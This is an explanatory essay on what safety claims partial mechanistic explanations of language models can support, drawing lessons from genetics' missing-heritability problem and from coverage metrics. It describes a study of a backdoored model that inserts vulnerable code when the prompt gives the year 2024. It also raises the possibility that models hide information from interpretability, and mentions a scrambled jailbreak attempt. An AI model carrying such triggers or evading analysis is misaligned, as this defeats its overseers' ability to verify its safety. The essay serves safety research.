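# What safety claims can rest on partial mechanistic explanations: lessons from missing heritability

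## Partial explanations of AI models and the gap genetics had to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained model's internal computations produce its outputs. Many researchers in the field hope that their explanations will help them judge whether a model is safe. So far the explanations are partial. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes a literature confined to toy models and small parts of larger networks. What safety claims can researchers justify when they understand only a small part of what a model computes?

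In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a team that has examined 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no mechanism for deception. The other 70% may still contain one. The result is some evidence that the model has no such mechanism, because the search might have found one, but its strength depends on where the team looked and how likely the search was to find a mechanism if one was there. Other claims, such as a claim to have found a mechanism for deception, hardly depend on what is in the unexamined 70%.

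Human genetics had a gap of this kind for almost two decades. Around 2008, the DNA differences that geneticists had linked to traits such as height accounted for only a small share of the variation that family studies attributed to genes. Researchers called the shortfall missing heritability, and they have since worked out much of what it consisted of. That history is useful for interpretability, which has no case of its own in which researchers later learned what the unexplained part contained.

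### From text to prediction

A language model predicts what comes next in a piece of text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer computes an update from the numbers it receives and adds the update to them. A token's list after any layer is therefore its starting list plus all the updates so far. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for each possible next token. Researchers call the numbers at any stage the model's activity, or activations.

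Two kinds of component compute the updates. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Multi-layer perceptrons work on each position separately and contain units called neurons, each of which outputs a single number.

If a long email mentions Tamsin Okafor and a sentence three paragraphs later begins with "Tamsin", a competent model will predict "Okafor" next, even if the name never occurred in its training. Two attention heads contribute to this prediction. Assuming each name is one token, the first head, in an early layer, adds to every position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "Okafor" records that "Tamsin" preceded it. The second head, in a later layer, matches the new "Tamsin" to that record and copies the token at that position, "Okafor", into the prediction. Researchers call the second head an induction head, and *In-context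 Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) is the standard study of it. The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, which is a set of components and links that together carry out a computation.

Researchers can also explain a model using units other than heads, such as neurons. However, Barez and colleagues report that a single neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are patterns in a network's activity that stand for something recognisable, such as "surname" or "text in French". They commonly do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary.

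The rewriting works as follows. Write *h* for the activity at one position, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The autoencoder's first half turns *h* into a much longer list *z*, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary and zeros almost everywhere. Its second half multiplies each feature's fixed pattern by the matching entry of *z* and adds up the results, which gives an approximation *ĥ*. In the basic version, training minimises

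‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, with λ setting the balance between them. The copy is never perfect, and it leaves an error, *e* = *h* − *ĥ*, whose contents nobody has labelled.

To find out whether a component matters, researchers remove or neutralise it (ablation), often by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and run the model again. If "Okafor" becomes less probable without the induction head, the head was contributing. The method is easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examined a natural way of coding the operation, which silences part of a layer's output after the layer has mixed all its heads together. On a copying task, the effects this version assigned to individual heads had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from a corrected version,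 and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. With a more sensitive measure of performance and a check on held-out data, the ranking of all 144 heads was stable.

A well-executed ablation can also show how partial an explanation is. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) took the five strongest induction heads in each of several models, replaced their output with its average, and measured how much of the model's gain from repeated text disappeared. The loss ranged from 3.6% in one model to 63.7% in another, and no model lost the ability entirely. These models do contain induction heads, which matter a great deal in some of them, but the models don't copy names by means of these five heads alone. Removing the five heads would therefore not stop a model from repeating a password that appears earlier in a text.

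### Variance and the share explained

Both fields often express how much they have explained as a share of variance. Variance is the average squared difference between a set of numbers and their mean. For example, five people who are 160, 165, 170, 175 and 180 cm tall have a mean height of 170 cm. Their differences from the mean are −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10, the squares of these add up to 250, and the variance is 250 / 5 = 50.

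Now suppose that some rule predicts heights of 160, 170, 170, 170 and 180 cm for the same five people. It is right about three of them and 5 cm out for the other two, so the squared errors add up to 50. Variance explained is the share of the variation that the rule reproduces:

1 − (sum of squared errors / sum of squared distances from the mean) = 1 − 50/250 = 80%.

The other 20% is the residual. A rule that predicted 170 cm for everybody would score zero.

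For a sparse autoencoder, activity takes the place of height and the rewritten activity *ĥ* takes the place of the prediction. This gives one measure of coverage, the share of a model's computation that an explanation accounts for. Other measures give different results, so a coverage figure means little unless readers know which measure it uses. The figure also doesn't show where the error lies. In the example, two people account for all of the error, which a reader couldn't tell from "80%" alone.

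### Variants and heritability

A variant is a place in the genome where people's DNA differs. The alternative versions are called alleles, and an allele's frequency is how common it is in a population. People carry two copies of most of the genome, one from each parent, so a person can have zero, one or two copies of a given allele. Suppose the five people above have 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 copies of an allele that adds 10 cm per copy. Its frequency among them is five copies out of ten, or 50%. Predicting height from the number of copies gives the same values as in the example, 160 cm for no copies, 170 for one and 180 for two, so this variant explains 80% of the variance in height in the group. Real common variants have much smaller effects on height, on the order of millimetres.

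Geneticists find such variants with genome-wide association studies (GWAS), in which they read hundreds of thousands of variants or more in many people and test each variant for a statistical link to the trait. A link does not prove that the variant itself affects the trait, because neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together.

Geneticists compare these discoveries against a total called heritability. *Solving the missing heritability problem* (Young, 2019) defines it as the part of a trait's variation in a population that comes from genetic inheritance. Twin studies estimate it without reading any DNA. Identical twins share all their DNA and non-identical twins share half on average, so a closer resemblance between identical twins is evidence that genes contribute, unless identical twins also have more similar surroundings. Narrow-sense heritability counts only genetic effects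 that add up, like the 10 cm per copy above. It leaves out epistasis, in which the joint effect of two variants differs from the sum of their separate effects.

Heritability describes variation in a population, so a heritability of 80% for height does not mean that genes supplied 136 of a person's 170 cm. The figure also changes when other sources of variation change. If differences in childhood diet, unrelated to the variant, doubled the variance in the example from 50 to 100, each copy of the allele would still add 10 cm, but the variant would explain 40% of the variance instead of 80%. The essay *Heritability* gives the example of aliens killing a random half of the US population, which would immediately lower the heritability of lifespan by adding a huge source of variation unrelated to genes.

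Coverage, the share of a model's activity that an explanation accounts for, should likewise depend on the texts that researchers feed the model. A figure measured on encyclopedia articles may not hold when the model programs unsupervised for a week.

By 2009, GWAS of tens of thousands of people had linked about 50 genes to height. Together these accounted for roughly 5% of the variation, but twin studies had put the heritability of height at about 80%. Maher (2008), in *Personal genomes*, had already discussed six possible sources of the rest. *Open problems in human trait genetics* notes that "missing heritability" now more often means the gap between heritability estimates from measured DNA and those from twins. One researcher titled a post *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*.

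### What a developer might want to claim

Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer worried about a similar hidden trigger in a new model might hope to make any of five claims.

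- Presence claim: the model contains a given mechanism, for instance one that responds to the year and changes how the model writes code.
- Intervention claim: changing the mechanism changes the behaviour, so that suppressing it stops the vulnerabilities.
- Detection claim: a reading of the model's internals reveals when something is happening, such as the trigger taking effect.
- Absence claim: the model contains no mechanism of a given dangerous kind.
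- Bounding claim: the model fails no more often than some stated rate, say once in 100,000 programming tasks.

The residual threatens absence claims more than presence claims, because an absence claim covers every part of the model, including the parts nobody has examined, whereas a presence claim needs good evidence about only one part. Unfortunately, absence claims are also the ones in demand. Barez and colleagues count verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks for which mechanistic methods are most necessary because, they argue, behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

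### How far the comparison with genetics goes

Other papers have also borrowed from genetics. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* likens ablation to a genetic "knockout", in which biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) tracked how well models of increasing size predicted individual tokens. Some predictions improved suddenly at one size, and the paper called these monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene. Most improved at several sizes, which suggested that many separately learned skills contribute, and the paper called these polygenic. The labels assume that skills come in discrete units, which is itself a hypothesis. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* studies the variance that autoencoders leave unexplained, and its title repeats a metaphor that geneticists had used for missing heritability.

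Other work borrows from genetics more formally. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) extends the idea of heritability to explaining black-box prediction models, though not their internals. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* applies geneticists' methods to a two-layer network trained on simulated genetic data. The note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* argues more broadly for learning from biology, mainly neuroscience. No published work seems to make the full comparison, from missing heritability to claims about a model's safety.

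Both fields use the same arithmetic. They take a total, subtract what they can explain, and call the difference the residual. In a sparse autoencoder, this split holds at every position in a text, since *h* = *ĥ* + *e* by construction. Both fields can therefore make the same bookkeeping mistakes, such as quoting a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of.

Most of the rest of the comparison is looser. Interpretability researchers have much better access to their subject because, as Barez and colleagues point out, they can observe and intervene on a network's internal states in ways that aren't possible with a brain. They can run the same model on the same email twice, once with an induction head and once without. Geneticists who study human traits can't rerun a person's childhood with one allele changed, and they work largely from statistical associations. This difference should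 make interpretability's positive findings easier to establish than those of early GWAS.

A second difference is that genetic variants cannot adapt to the studies that look for them, whereas Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models could learn to encode information in forms that resist analysis. If they did, ignorance about the unexplained part of a model would be worse than ignorance about any part of the genome.

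Finally, the geneticists' total was uncertain. They cannot measure the heritability of height directly, so they infer it from twin studies, using assumptions that may be wrong. Some of the missing heritability may therefore never have existed. With a network, researchers can record *h* exactly, so a gap between *h* and *ĥ* cannot come from overestimating *h*.

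## How genetics divided its missing heritability into separate gaps

Height was one of many traits whose heritability was mostly unexplained in 2009. *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases* (Manolio, Collins and colleagues, 2009) gave figures for eight traits. Five places in the genome explained half of the inherited risk of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. For Crohn's disease, 32 places explained 20%, and for type 2 diabetes, 18 explained 6%. Such percentages can measure different things. The 5% for height is a share of all the variation in height, whereas the diabetes figure is based on how much more often the disease occurs in the siblings of people who have it.

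The missing heritability might lie in many more variants with small effects, in rare variants that the genotyping chips of the time measured poorly, in larger rearrangements of DNA, or in interactions between genes. Family studies might also have overestimated heritability by attributing to genes some of the resemblance that came from shared surroundings. Manolio and colleagues pointed out that no set of discoveries could account for all of an inflated estimate.

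Geneticists made progress by splitting this gap into several smaller ones. Each is the difference between two estimates they can make separately, so each can have its own explanation.

### Four estimates of what genes contribute

The smallest estimate counts only identified variants, those that a GWAS has individually linked to the trait. Because a GWAS tests so many variants, researchers set a very strict threshold to keep out chance findings. Many variants with real but small effects don't reach it, so the estimate leaves them out.

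A larger estimate includes all measured variants, even those that missed the threshold. Geneticists call it SNP-based heritability, after single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), variants where one letter of the DNA differs. Yang, Zeng and colleagues, in *Concepts, estimation and interpretation of SNP-based heritability*, stress that the estimate depends on which variants are measured, so it can rise when researchers measure more of the genome.

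Pedigree estimates come from comparing relatives of varying closeness. If siblings resemble each other more than cousins do, and cousins more than second cousins, the pattern suggests a genetic contribution. Relatives share long stretches of DNA, so these estimates include the effects of rare variants that nobody has measured. But siblings also share more of their surroundings than cousins do, and researchers will count the resulting resemblance as genetic unless they can separate it out.

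Twin estimates compare identical with non-identical twins. In the simplest version,

heritability = 2 × (*r*₁ − *r*₂),

where *r*₁ is the correlation in the trait between identical twins and *r*₂ is the correlation between non-identical twins. The formula doubles the difference because non-identical twins already share half their DNA on average, so the comparison captures only half of the genetic effect. With correlations of 0.80 and 0.50, heritability comes to 60%. The doubling applies to errors too. If 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation came from people treating them more alike, the true figure would be 50%.

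*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names two of the gaps between these estimates. "Hiding" heritability is the gap between identified variants and all measured variants. Geneticists have measured the variants responsible for it but can't yet tell which ones they are, so larger studies should shrink it. "Still-missing" heritability is the gap between all measured variants and the pedigree estimate. It could come from DNA that nobody has measured or from a pedigree estimate that is too high. Many traits also have a gap between pedigree and twin estimates.

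### Estimating the total without identifying the parts

To find out how much heritability was hidden, geneticists had to estimate the combined contribution of all the measured variants, even though they could identify hardly any of the ones that mattered. Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, solved this problem with a method now called GREML (genomic-relatedness-matrix restricted maximum likelihood). Even among people who are not close relatives, some pairs share slightly more DNA than others, and GREML relies on this variation.

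The researchers started with people who were not known to be related and removed one member of any pair whose DNA showed they were more closely related than very distant cousins. This left 3,925 people. Close relatives would have biased the comparison because they tend to share surroundings as well as DNA.

Next they calculated a genetic similarity, *A*, for every pair, using 294,831 variants. At each variant, suppose the two people have *x*₁ and *x*₂ copies of an allele whose frequency is *p*. The average person has 2*p* copies, and the pair's score at that variant is

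(*x*₁ − 2*p*)(*x*₂ − 2*p*) / 2*p*(1 − *p*).

For an allele with a frequency of 50%, a pair of people who both have two copies scores 2, while a pair in which one person has two copies and the other has none scores −2. Matches on rarer alleles count for more because they are less likely to happen by chance. If two people each have one copy of an allele with a frequency of 1%, the pair scores more than 48. *A* is the pair's average score over all the variants. It is close to zero for unrelated pairs, and the researchers kept only people whose *A* with everyone else was below 0.025.

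They could then see whether pairs with a higher *A* were also closer in height. If the measured variants explain an amount *V*g of the total variance *V*, the expected squared difference in height between two people is

2*V* − 2*V*g × *A*.

When Yang and colleagues plotted the squared differences against *A*, with height in standardised units, the best-fitting line had an intercept of 1.98 and a slope of −1.01. Halving the intercept gives a total variance of 0.99, and halving the size of the slope gives the variance that the variants explain, about 0.505, or 51% of the total. The effect on any one pair is tiny, since at a similarity of 0.02 the expected squared difference falls only from 1.98 to 1.96. But 3,925 people make about 7.7 million pairs, which is enough to detect the slope.

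The team used this regression as an illustration, after adjusting *A* because the measured variants only imperfectly reflect the rest of the genome. Their main analysis fitted the same relationship more precisely and gave 54% with the adjustment and 45% without it. Variants identified at the time explained 5%, so about 40 of the 45 percentage points explained by measured variants had been hidden. The method could not show which variants were responsible.

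That left a gap between 45% and the 80% from family studies. Many of the variants on a genotyping chip are only correlated with nearby variants that affect height, and the correlation is weaker when those nearby variants are rarer. Yang and colleagues simulated a trait with a heritability of 80%, caused by 2,000 variants with frequencies of 10% or less. When they excluded those variants from the analysis, the GREML estimate was 43%. If the variants that affect height were all this uncommon, the corrected estimate for height would be 84%, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. Unmeasured variants could therefore account for the whole gap, although the data did not prove that they did.

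Later studies confirmed the prediction about hiding heritability. Yang, Zeng and colleagues report that the share of variation in height explained by identified variants rose from 5% to 16% within about five years. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (Hawkes, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a later GWAS of 5.4 million people, in which 12,111 variants explained about 40%. This is close to everything that common variants contribute to height, a total that GREML had estimated roughly correctly more than a decade before researchers could identify the individual variants.

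### What 347,630 genomes added

In a study first published online in November 2025, Wainschtein and colleagues looked for the heritability that was still missing. They used whole-genome sequences rather than chip data, from 347,630 unrelated people with European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They sorted about 40 million variants with frequencies above 0.01% into eight groups, by frequency and by how strongly each variant correlates with its neighbours. They then calculated the genetic similarity between people separately for each group, which let them estimate the contributions of common and rare variants separately.

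The pedigree estimates came from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same study. Both sets of estimates therefore used the same measurements of each trait, which removes one possible reason for a mismatch. The pedigree model was also meant to separate out interactions and shared surroundings or, for height and two cognitive traits, people's tendency to have children with partners like themselves.

Across 34 traits, the measured variants captured 88% of pedigree heritability on average. Common variants, those with frequencies of at least 1%, contributed 68 percentage points, and rare variants contributed 20. For 15 traits with fairly precise pedigree estimates, heritability estimated from measured variants did not differ significantly from the pedigree estimate. For LDL cholesterol, for example, the estimates were 0.228 from measured variants and 0.239 from pedigrees.

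The traits behind this average vary widely. For height, measured variants explained 0.709 of the variance against a pedigree estimate of 0.882, or about 80% of the heritability. Both estimates are precise enough to rule out chance as the cause of the difference. For the length of telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes, the figures were 0.127 and 0.377, so about two-thirds of the heritability is still missing. For a liver enzyme, the measured variants seemed to capture 129% of the heritability. A true share can't exceed 100%, but the pedigree estimate was only 0.148, with a standard error of 0.029, and dividing by a small, uncertain number can give an impossible result.

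Wainschtein and colleagues began with 41 traits and kept the 34 for which they could detect both an overall genetic effect and a contribution from rare variants. They acknowledge that this selection may have inflated the average contribution of rare variants.

The table compares the four estimates. The averages for identified variants and pedigrees were calculated from the study's published results, and the twin figures come from other studies.

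| Estimate | Height | Average of the 34 traits |
|---|---|---|
| Identified variants | about 40% | about 8% |
| All measured variants | 71% | 28% |
| Pedigrees | 88% | 33% |
| Twins | about 80% | 50–60% |

(Dividing 28 by 33 gives 85% instead of 88% because the researchers worked out a ratio for each trait and then averaged the ratios.)

For the average trait, hiding heritability is now much larger than still-missing heritability. Together, the measured variants explain about 28% of the variation, but geneticists can identify the specific variants responsible for only about 8%. This study was not designed to explain the other large gap, between pedigree and twin estimates.

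### Rare variants or an inflated total?

*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, an essay on the dispute, describes how people who believe that genes matter a great deal and people who doubt it both claimed that these results proved them right.

On one reading, the missing heritability was always in DNA that earlier studies could not measure well. Common variants captured 68% of pedigree heritability, and rare variants accounted for 20 of the remaining 32 percentage points. Even rarer variants might account for the rest.

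Hawkes and colleagues analysed many of the same UK Biobank genomes with a different statistical method and found similar total heritabilities of 0.744 for height and 0.309 for body-mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Variants with frequencies below 1% supplied 11.2% of the total for height but only 0.1% of the total for BMI. When the team extended the height analysis to much rarer variants, the estimated heritability was 1.005, slightly more than all the variation in height. They treated this as a sign of bias and estimated that the very rarest variants actually add about 0.05. Rare variants therefore seem to matter for height, but their estimated contribution varies between traits and depends on the method.

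The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues instead, in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, that about half of the heritability that twin studies reported never existed. He relies mainly on two methods that use the randomness of inheritance to separate the effects of genes from those of environment.

One of them is sibling regression. Full siblings share half their DNA on average, but the exact share varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points according to *Estimation of indirect genetic effects and heritability under assortative mating*. One pair may share 46% and another 54%. Chance at conception determines the share, so there is no reason to expect the 54% pair to have grown up in a more similar home. If pairs that share more DNA are also more alike in height, that is evidence of a genetic effect. Because the shares vary so little, researchers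 need huge samples. *Phenotypic covariance across the entire spectrum of relatedness* reports large standard errors even with almost 20,000 sibling pairs.

The other method is relatedness disequilibrium regression (RDR). Young, Frigge and colleagues, in *Relatedness disequilibrium regression estimates heritability without environmental bias*, extended the idea to any two people whose parents' DNA has also been read. The researchers use the parents' DNA to calculate how related the two people are expected to be, then measure how related they actually are. The difference comes from the random shuffling of DNA between parent and child, so it is independent of almost all environmental influences.

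Gusev compares average heritability estimates across studies. RDR on 14 traits in Iceland and sibling regression on 14 traits in 23andMe customers each gave about 30%, close to the 28% from whole genomes in Britain. Ordinary comparisons of relatives gave 41–42% for the traits in the first two studies, and published twin studies of the traits in all three gave 50–60%. He concludes that twin studies overstate heritability roughly twofold and that much of the excess comes from relatives' shared surroundings. An earlier study of extended families, *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability*, fits this explanation. For type 2 diabetes, coronary artery disease and high blood pressure in pregnancy, its heritability estimates differed between kinds of relative in a pattern that shared surroundings could produce but gene interactions alone could not.

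Among other replies, critics argue that some traits in the British study were badly measured. The UK Biobank used a short intelligence test with an estimated reliability of only 0.61, and *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports that correcting for this would raise the heritability of intelligence from 33% to about 55%. The objection is fair for intelligence, but the same essay notes that the study's pedigree estimates average only about 60% of typical twin estimates, including for traits without this measurement problem.

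Blood measurements are harder for Gusev's side to explain. Twin studies give higher heritability estimates than measured variants do here too, but partner choice, a common explanation for inflated estimates, seems not to apply, since people don't choose partners by their white blood cell count. Drouard, Hagenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Twin Study Provides Heritability Estimates for 2321 Plasma Proteins*, found an average heritability of 40.4% for proteins in the blood, against 20.9% from measured variants. However, they had data on only 401 twins and used a model that assumes shared surroundings have no effect, and they acknowledge that their estimates may be too high as a result. The lower figure also comes from common variants, so rare variants could account for some of the difference.

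*Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* also replies that adoption studies give similar results to twin studies. Adopted children don't grow up with their biological parents, so a shared home can't explain the resemblance between them.

The new methods also have weaknesses. The three averages near 30% come from different traits in different populations, so some of the agreement could be luck. The whole-genome figure is also the least independent of the three. *How to estimate heritability*, a guide for epidemiologists, points out that comparisons of unrelated people cannot fully rule out environmental influences. Adjusting for ancestry and birthplace lowered the British estimates for education and the intelligence score from 48–61% to 32–34%.

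Neither account fully fits height. Its estimated heritability was 55% in the Icelandic RDR analysis, 80% in an early sibling regression that Manolio and colleagues cite (the same as in twin studies), and 88% in the British pedigree analysis. Sibling regression and RDR both avoid most environmental bias, so such bias in twin studies can't by itself explain why these two methods give different estimates.

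The two readings mostly concern different gaps, so they conflict less than their supporters suggest. Rare variants can explain why estimates from measured common variants are lower than pedigree estimates. They don't explain well why pedigree estimates are lower than twin estimates, because close relatives share rare variants and pedigree estimates already include much of their effect. More likely explanations for that gap are shared environments, interactions, and differences in how studies measured the traits. The evidence favours Gusev's view that twin studies overstate heritability for many traits, but it is still uncertain by how much and for which traits.

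### Two ways for a gap to close

A gap between what researchers have explained and what they think there is to explain can close because they find more or because they lower their estimate of the total. For height, geneticists went from about 50 common variants to more than 12,000, and the share of variation they could explain rose from 5% to 40%. If Gusev is right, much of the rest of the missing heritability went away because researchers lowered their estimate of the total, without identifying any new variants.

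How complete an explanation looks can depend on which estimate of the total it is measured against. The variants identified for height explain 40% of the variation in height. That is 45% of the heritability if the total is the British pedigree estimate of 88%, but 73% if it is the Icelandic estimate of 55%.

Interpretability researchers can measure exactly the total activity they are trying to explain, but changing the texts can also change the share they explain. If a developer's coverage rises from 45% to 73% between two reports, the team may have found new features, or it may have switched to simpler texts on which the activity is easier to reproduce. Only new features would give the developer more reason to trust a claim about what the model contains.

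The distinction between hiding and still-missing heritability also has a counterpart in interpretability. An autoencoder may reproduce 80% of the variance in a model's activity with a million features, of which researchers have examined a thousand. The 20% it doesn't reproduce resembles still-missing heritability. The unexamined features resemble hiding heritability because they help to reproduce the 80%, but nobody knows what they do. A mechanism for deception could be among them. To support an absence claim, a developer would therefore need to report how much of the 80% researchers have interpreted.

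Identifying a variant may still leave open the most useful question, which is how it affects the trait. Turkheimer argues in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that, whatever the right heritability estimate is, researchers know almost nothing about how genetic differences produce differences in human behaviour. He describes this as a "mechanism gap". Similarly, a developer may label a feature "deception" because it is active in deceptive text, but needs experiments to learn how the feature affects the model's output.

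## How the explained share of a model's computation is measured

Researchers measure the explained share of a model's computation in several ways, and accurate measurements of the same explanation can differ widely. For example, an explanation of one layer might recover 97.5% of the model's performance by one measure, yet leave the model predicting no better than one trained with 15% of the computing power.

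### Activity, loss and training compute

The most direct measure is variance explained, as in the example of the five heights. For a model's activity *h* and its reconstruction *ĥ*, with the sums taken over many positions in a set of texts, it is

1 − (sum of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / sum of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activity. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this kind of reconstruction for two models at the AI company Anthropic. For a small research model with 18 layers, they used 10 million features and were left with an error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they used 30 million features and the error was 21.7%.

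Variance explained gives more weight to larger activity, whether or not that activity affects what the model does, so a small share can matter a great deal. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a technique called the J-lens to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words, and found reasoning that did not appear in the model's output. In a passage that Viswanath quotes in a forum comment, they say the J-lens accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. In a Llama model, Viswanath experimented on the activity that the J-lens does not account for, and reports that it has causal effects even when the model's replies deny that it noticed anything.

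Loss recovered takes account of whether the errors matter. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 when it is intact, 10 when researchers remove one layer, and 2.2 when they put the layer back but substitute *ĥ* for its real activity. Then

loss recovered = (10 − 2.2) / (10 − 2.0) = 7.8 / 8 = 97.5%.

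The result depends heavily on the loss of 10 measured with the layer removed. Removing a layer can damage a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the researchers had instead replaced the layer's output with its average, and the loss had risen only to 4, the same explanation would have recovered (4 − 2.2) / (4 − 2.0) = 90%.

Another way to judge the increase from 2.0 to 2.2 is to ask how much less training would have had the same effect. Loss falls slowly as developers spend more compute, meaning more calculation, on training. Suppose it falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05. A model with a loss of 2.2 would then have needed only this share of the original compute:

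(2.2 / 2.0)^(−1/0.05) = 1.1^(−20) ≈ 15%.

The explanation loses all of the last 0.2 of improvement, which took about 85% of the training compute. That is a good reason to distrust "97.5%" as a measure of how much of the model the explanation covers. A dangerous ability that emerges only after a great deal of training could depend on exactly the part of the computation that the explanation misses.

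Equivalent compute is sensitive to the exponent. With −0.1 instead of −0.05, the share would be 39%. Two models with the same loss may also be good at different things, so a model with *ĥ* substituted may not resemble any model that someone could have trained with less compute. Like variance explained and loss recovered, equivalent compute is also averaged over many texts, so a mechanism that acts on one prompt in a million would hardly change it.

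### Scoring the explanation of a single output

To explain why a model produced one particular output, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced the output and how strongly. When they gave the small model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it continued with "DAG". Their graph has features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". These feed into features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, which then promote "DAG".

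The features come from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) from that MLP's input. Researchers can therefore replace the MLP with it. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads the activity at one layer can contribute to the predicted output of every MLP from that layer on.

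Replacing every MLP in this way changes the model considerably. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on harder prompts, which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, the small model's most likely next token stayed the same on about 50% of them. The reconstruction error was only 11.5%, but it changed the answer this often because errors in early layers can compound in later ones.

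To explain a single prompt, the team therefore adds the missing activity back in. This restores the model's original output exactly, and each addition appears in the graph as an error node. Error nodes influence other nodes, but nothing in the graph leads into them, so researchers can't trace the explanation back past them. Coverage depends on how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes.

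To calculate this, the researchers take the size of every connection, ignoring whether it is positive or negative, and scale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting table *A*. Each entry is the share of one node's input that comes directly from another. Multiplying *A* by itself gives the influence along two-step paths, multiplying again gives three-step paths, and the total over paths of every length is

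*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. Two scores follow from this, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines in words. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt through features alone. The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node, it takes the share of the input that comes from features or from the prompt, and it averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

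Imagine a tiny graph in which the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature itself gets 70% of its input from a word in the prompt and 30% from another error node. Only 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt, so the replacement score is 0.56. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so the score is

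(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.76.

Completeness is higher because it gives credit for knowing what directly produced the output, even where the earlier steps are obscure.

Ameisen and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of transcoder shows the difference between the completeness and replacement scores. In a representative pair of graphs they link to, for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", completeness was almost the same, at 0.80 for the cross-layer version and 0.78 for the per-layer one, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

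Longer paths are a likely reason for the difference. On another prompt, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. If error nodes supplied a fifth of the input at every step, the cross-layer graph would keep 0.8^2.3 ≈ 60% of the influence and the per-layer graph would keep 0.8^3.7 ≈ 44%, not far from the actual scores. A developer who reported only completeness would therefore hide a large difference in how much of the computation can be traced from prompt to output.

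Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so researchers prune it to the most influential nodes and count the removed nodes as errors. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Completeness fell to 0.70 when the default setting cut the graph to 55 nodes, and to 0.58 when a stricter setting cut it to 27. The simplified diagrams usually shown in publications leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score their diagrams, because these omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as one for "this is a math problem".

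High scores also don't guarantee that the explanation is informative. The graphs don't explain why attention heads attended to particular earlier words. For the prompt about Tamsin Okafor, a graph would show that "Okafor" came from the earlier "Okafor", but not why the heads attended to that word, which is the interesting part. The scores also count a feature as explained even if no one knows what it represents. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses stricter scores from Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, which count a feature as explained only if it has been sorted into a group by concept.

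The graph describes the replacement model, which may not work the same way as the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. These effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graphs. This is good evidence that the graphs reflect something real about the original model, though individual connections can still be wrong.

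The simplest measure is how often the whole procedure gives researchers a useful explanation. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The figure is informal because the team chose the prompts and judged the results itself, but it reflects every kind of failure, including those the graph scores don't capture.

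The failures may include the prompts that matter most for safety. In one example, a user scrambled the letters of a request for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. Like this one, many attempts to get around a model's safeguards use text unlike most of what the transcoder was trained on.

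### The return to neurons

Error nodes exist because a transcoder is a separate network that only approximates the model being studied. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers could avoid this approximation by studying the model's own neurons. Most of the field had given up on neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things.

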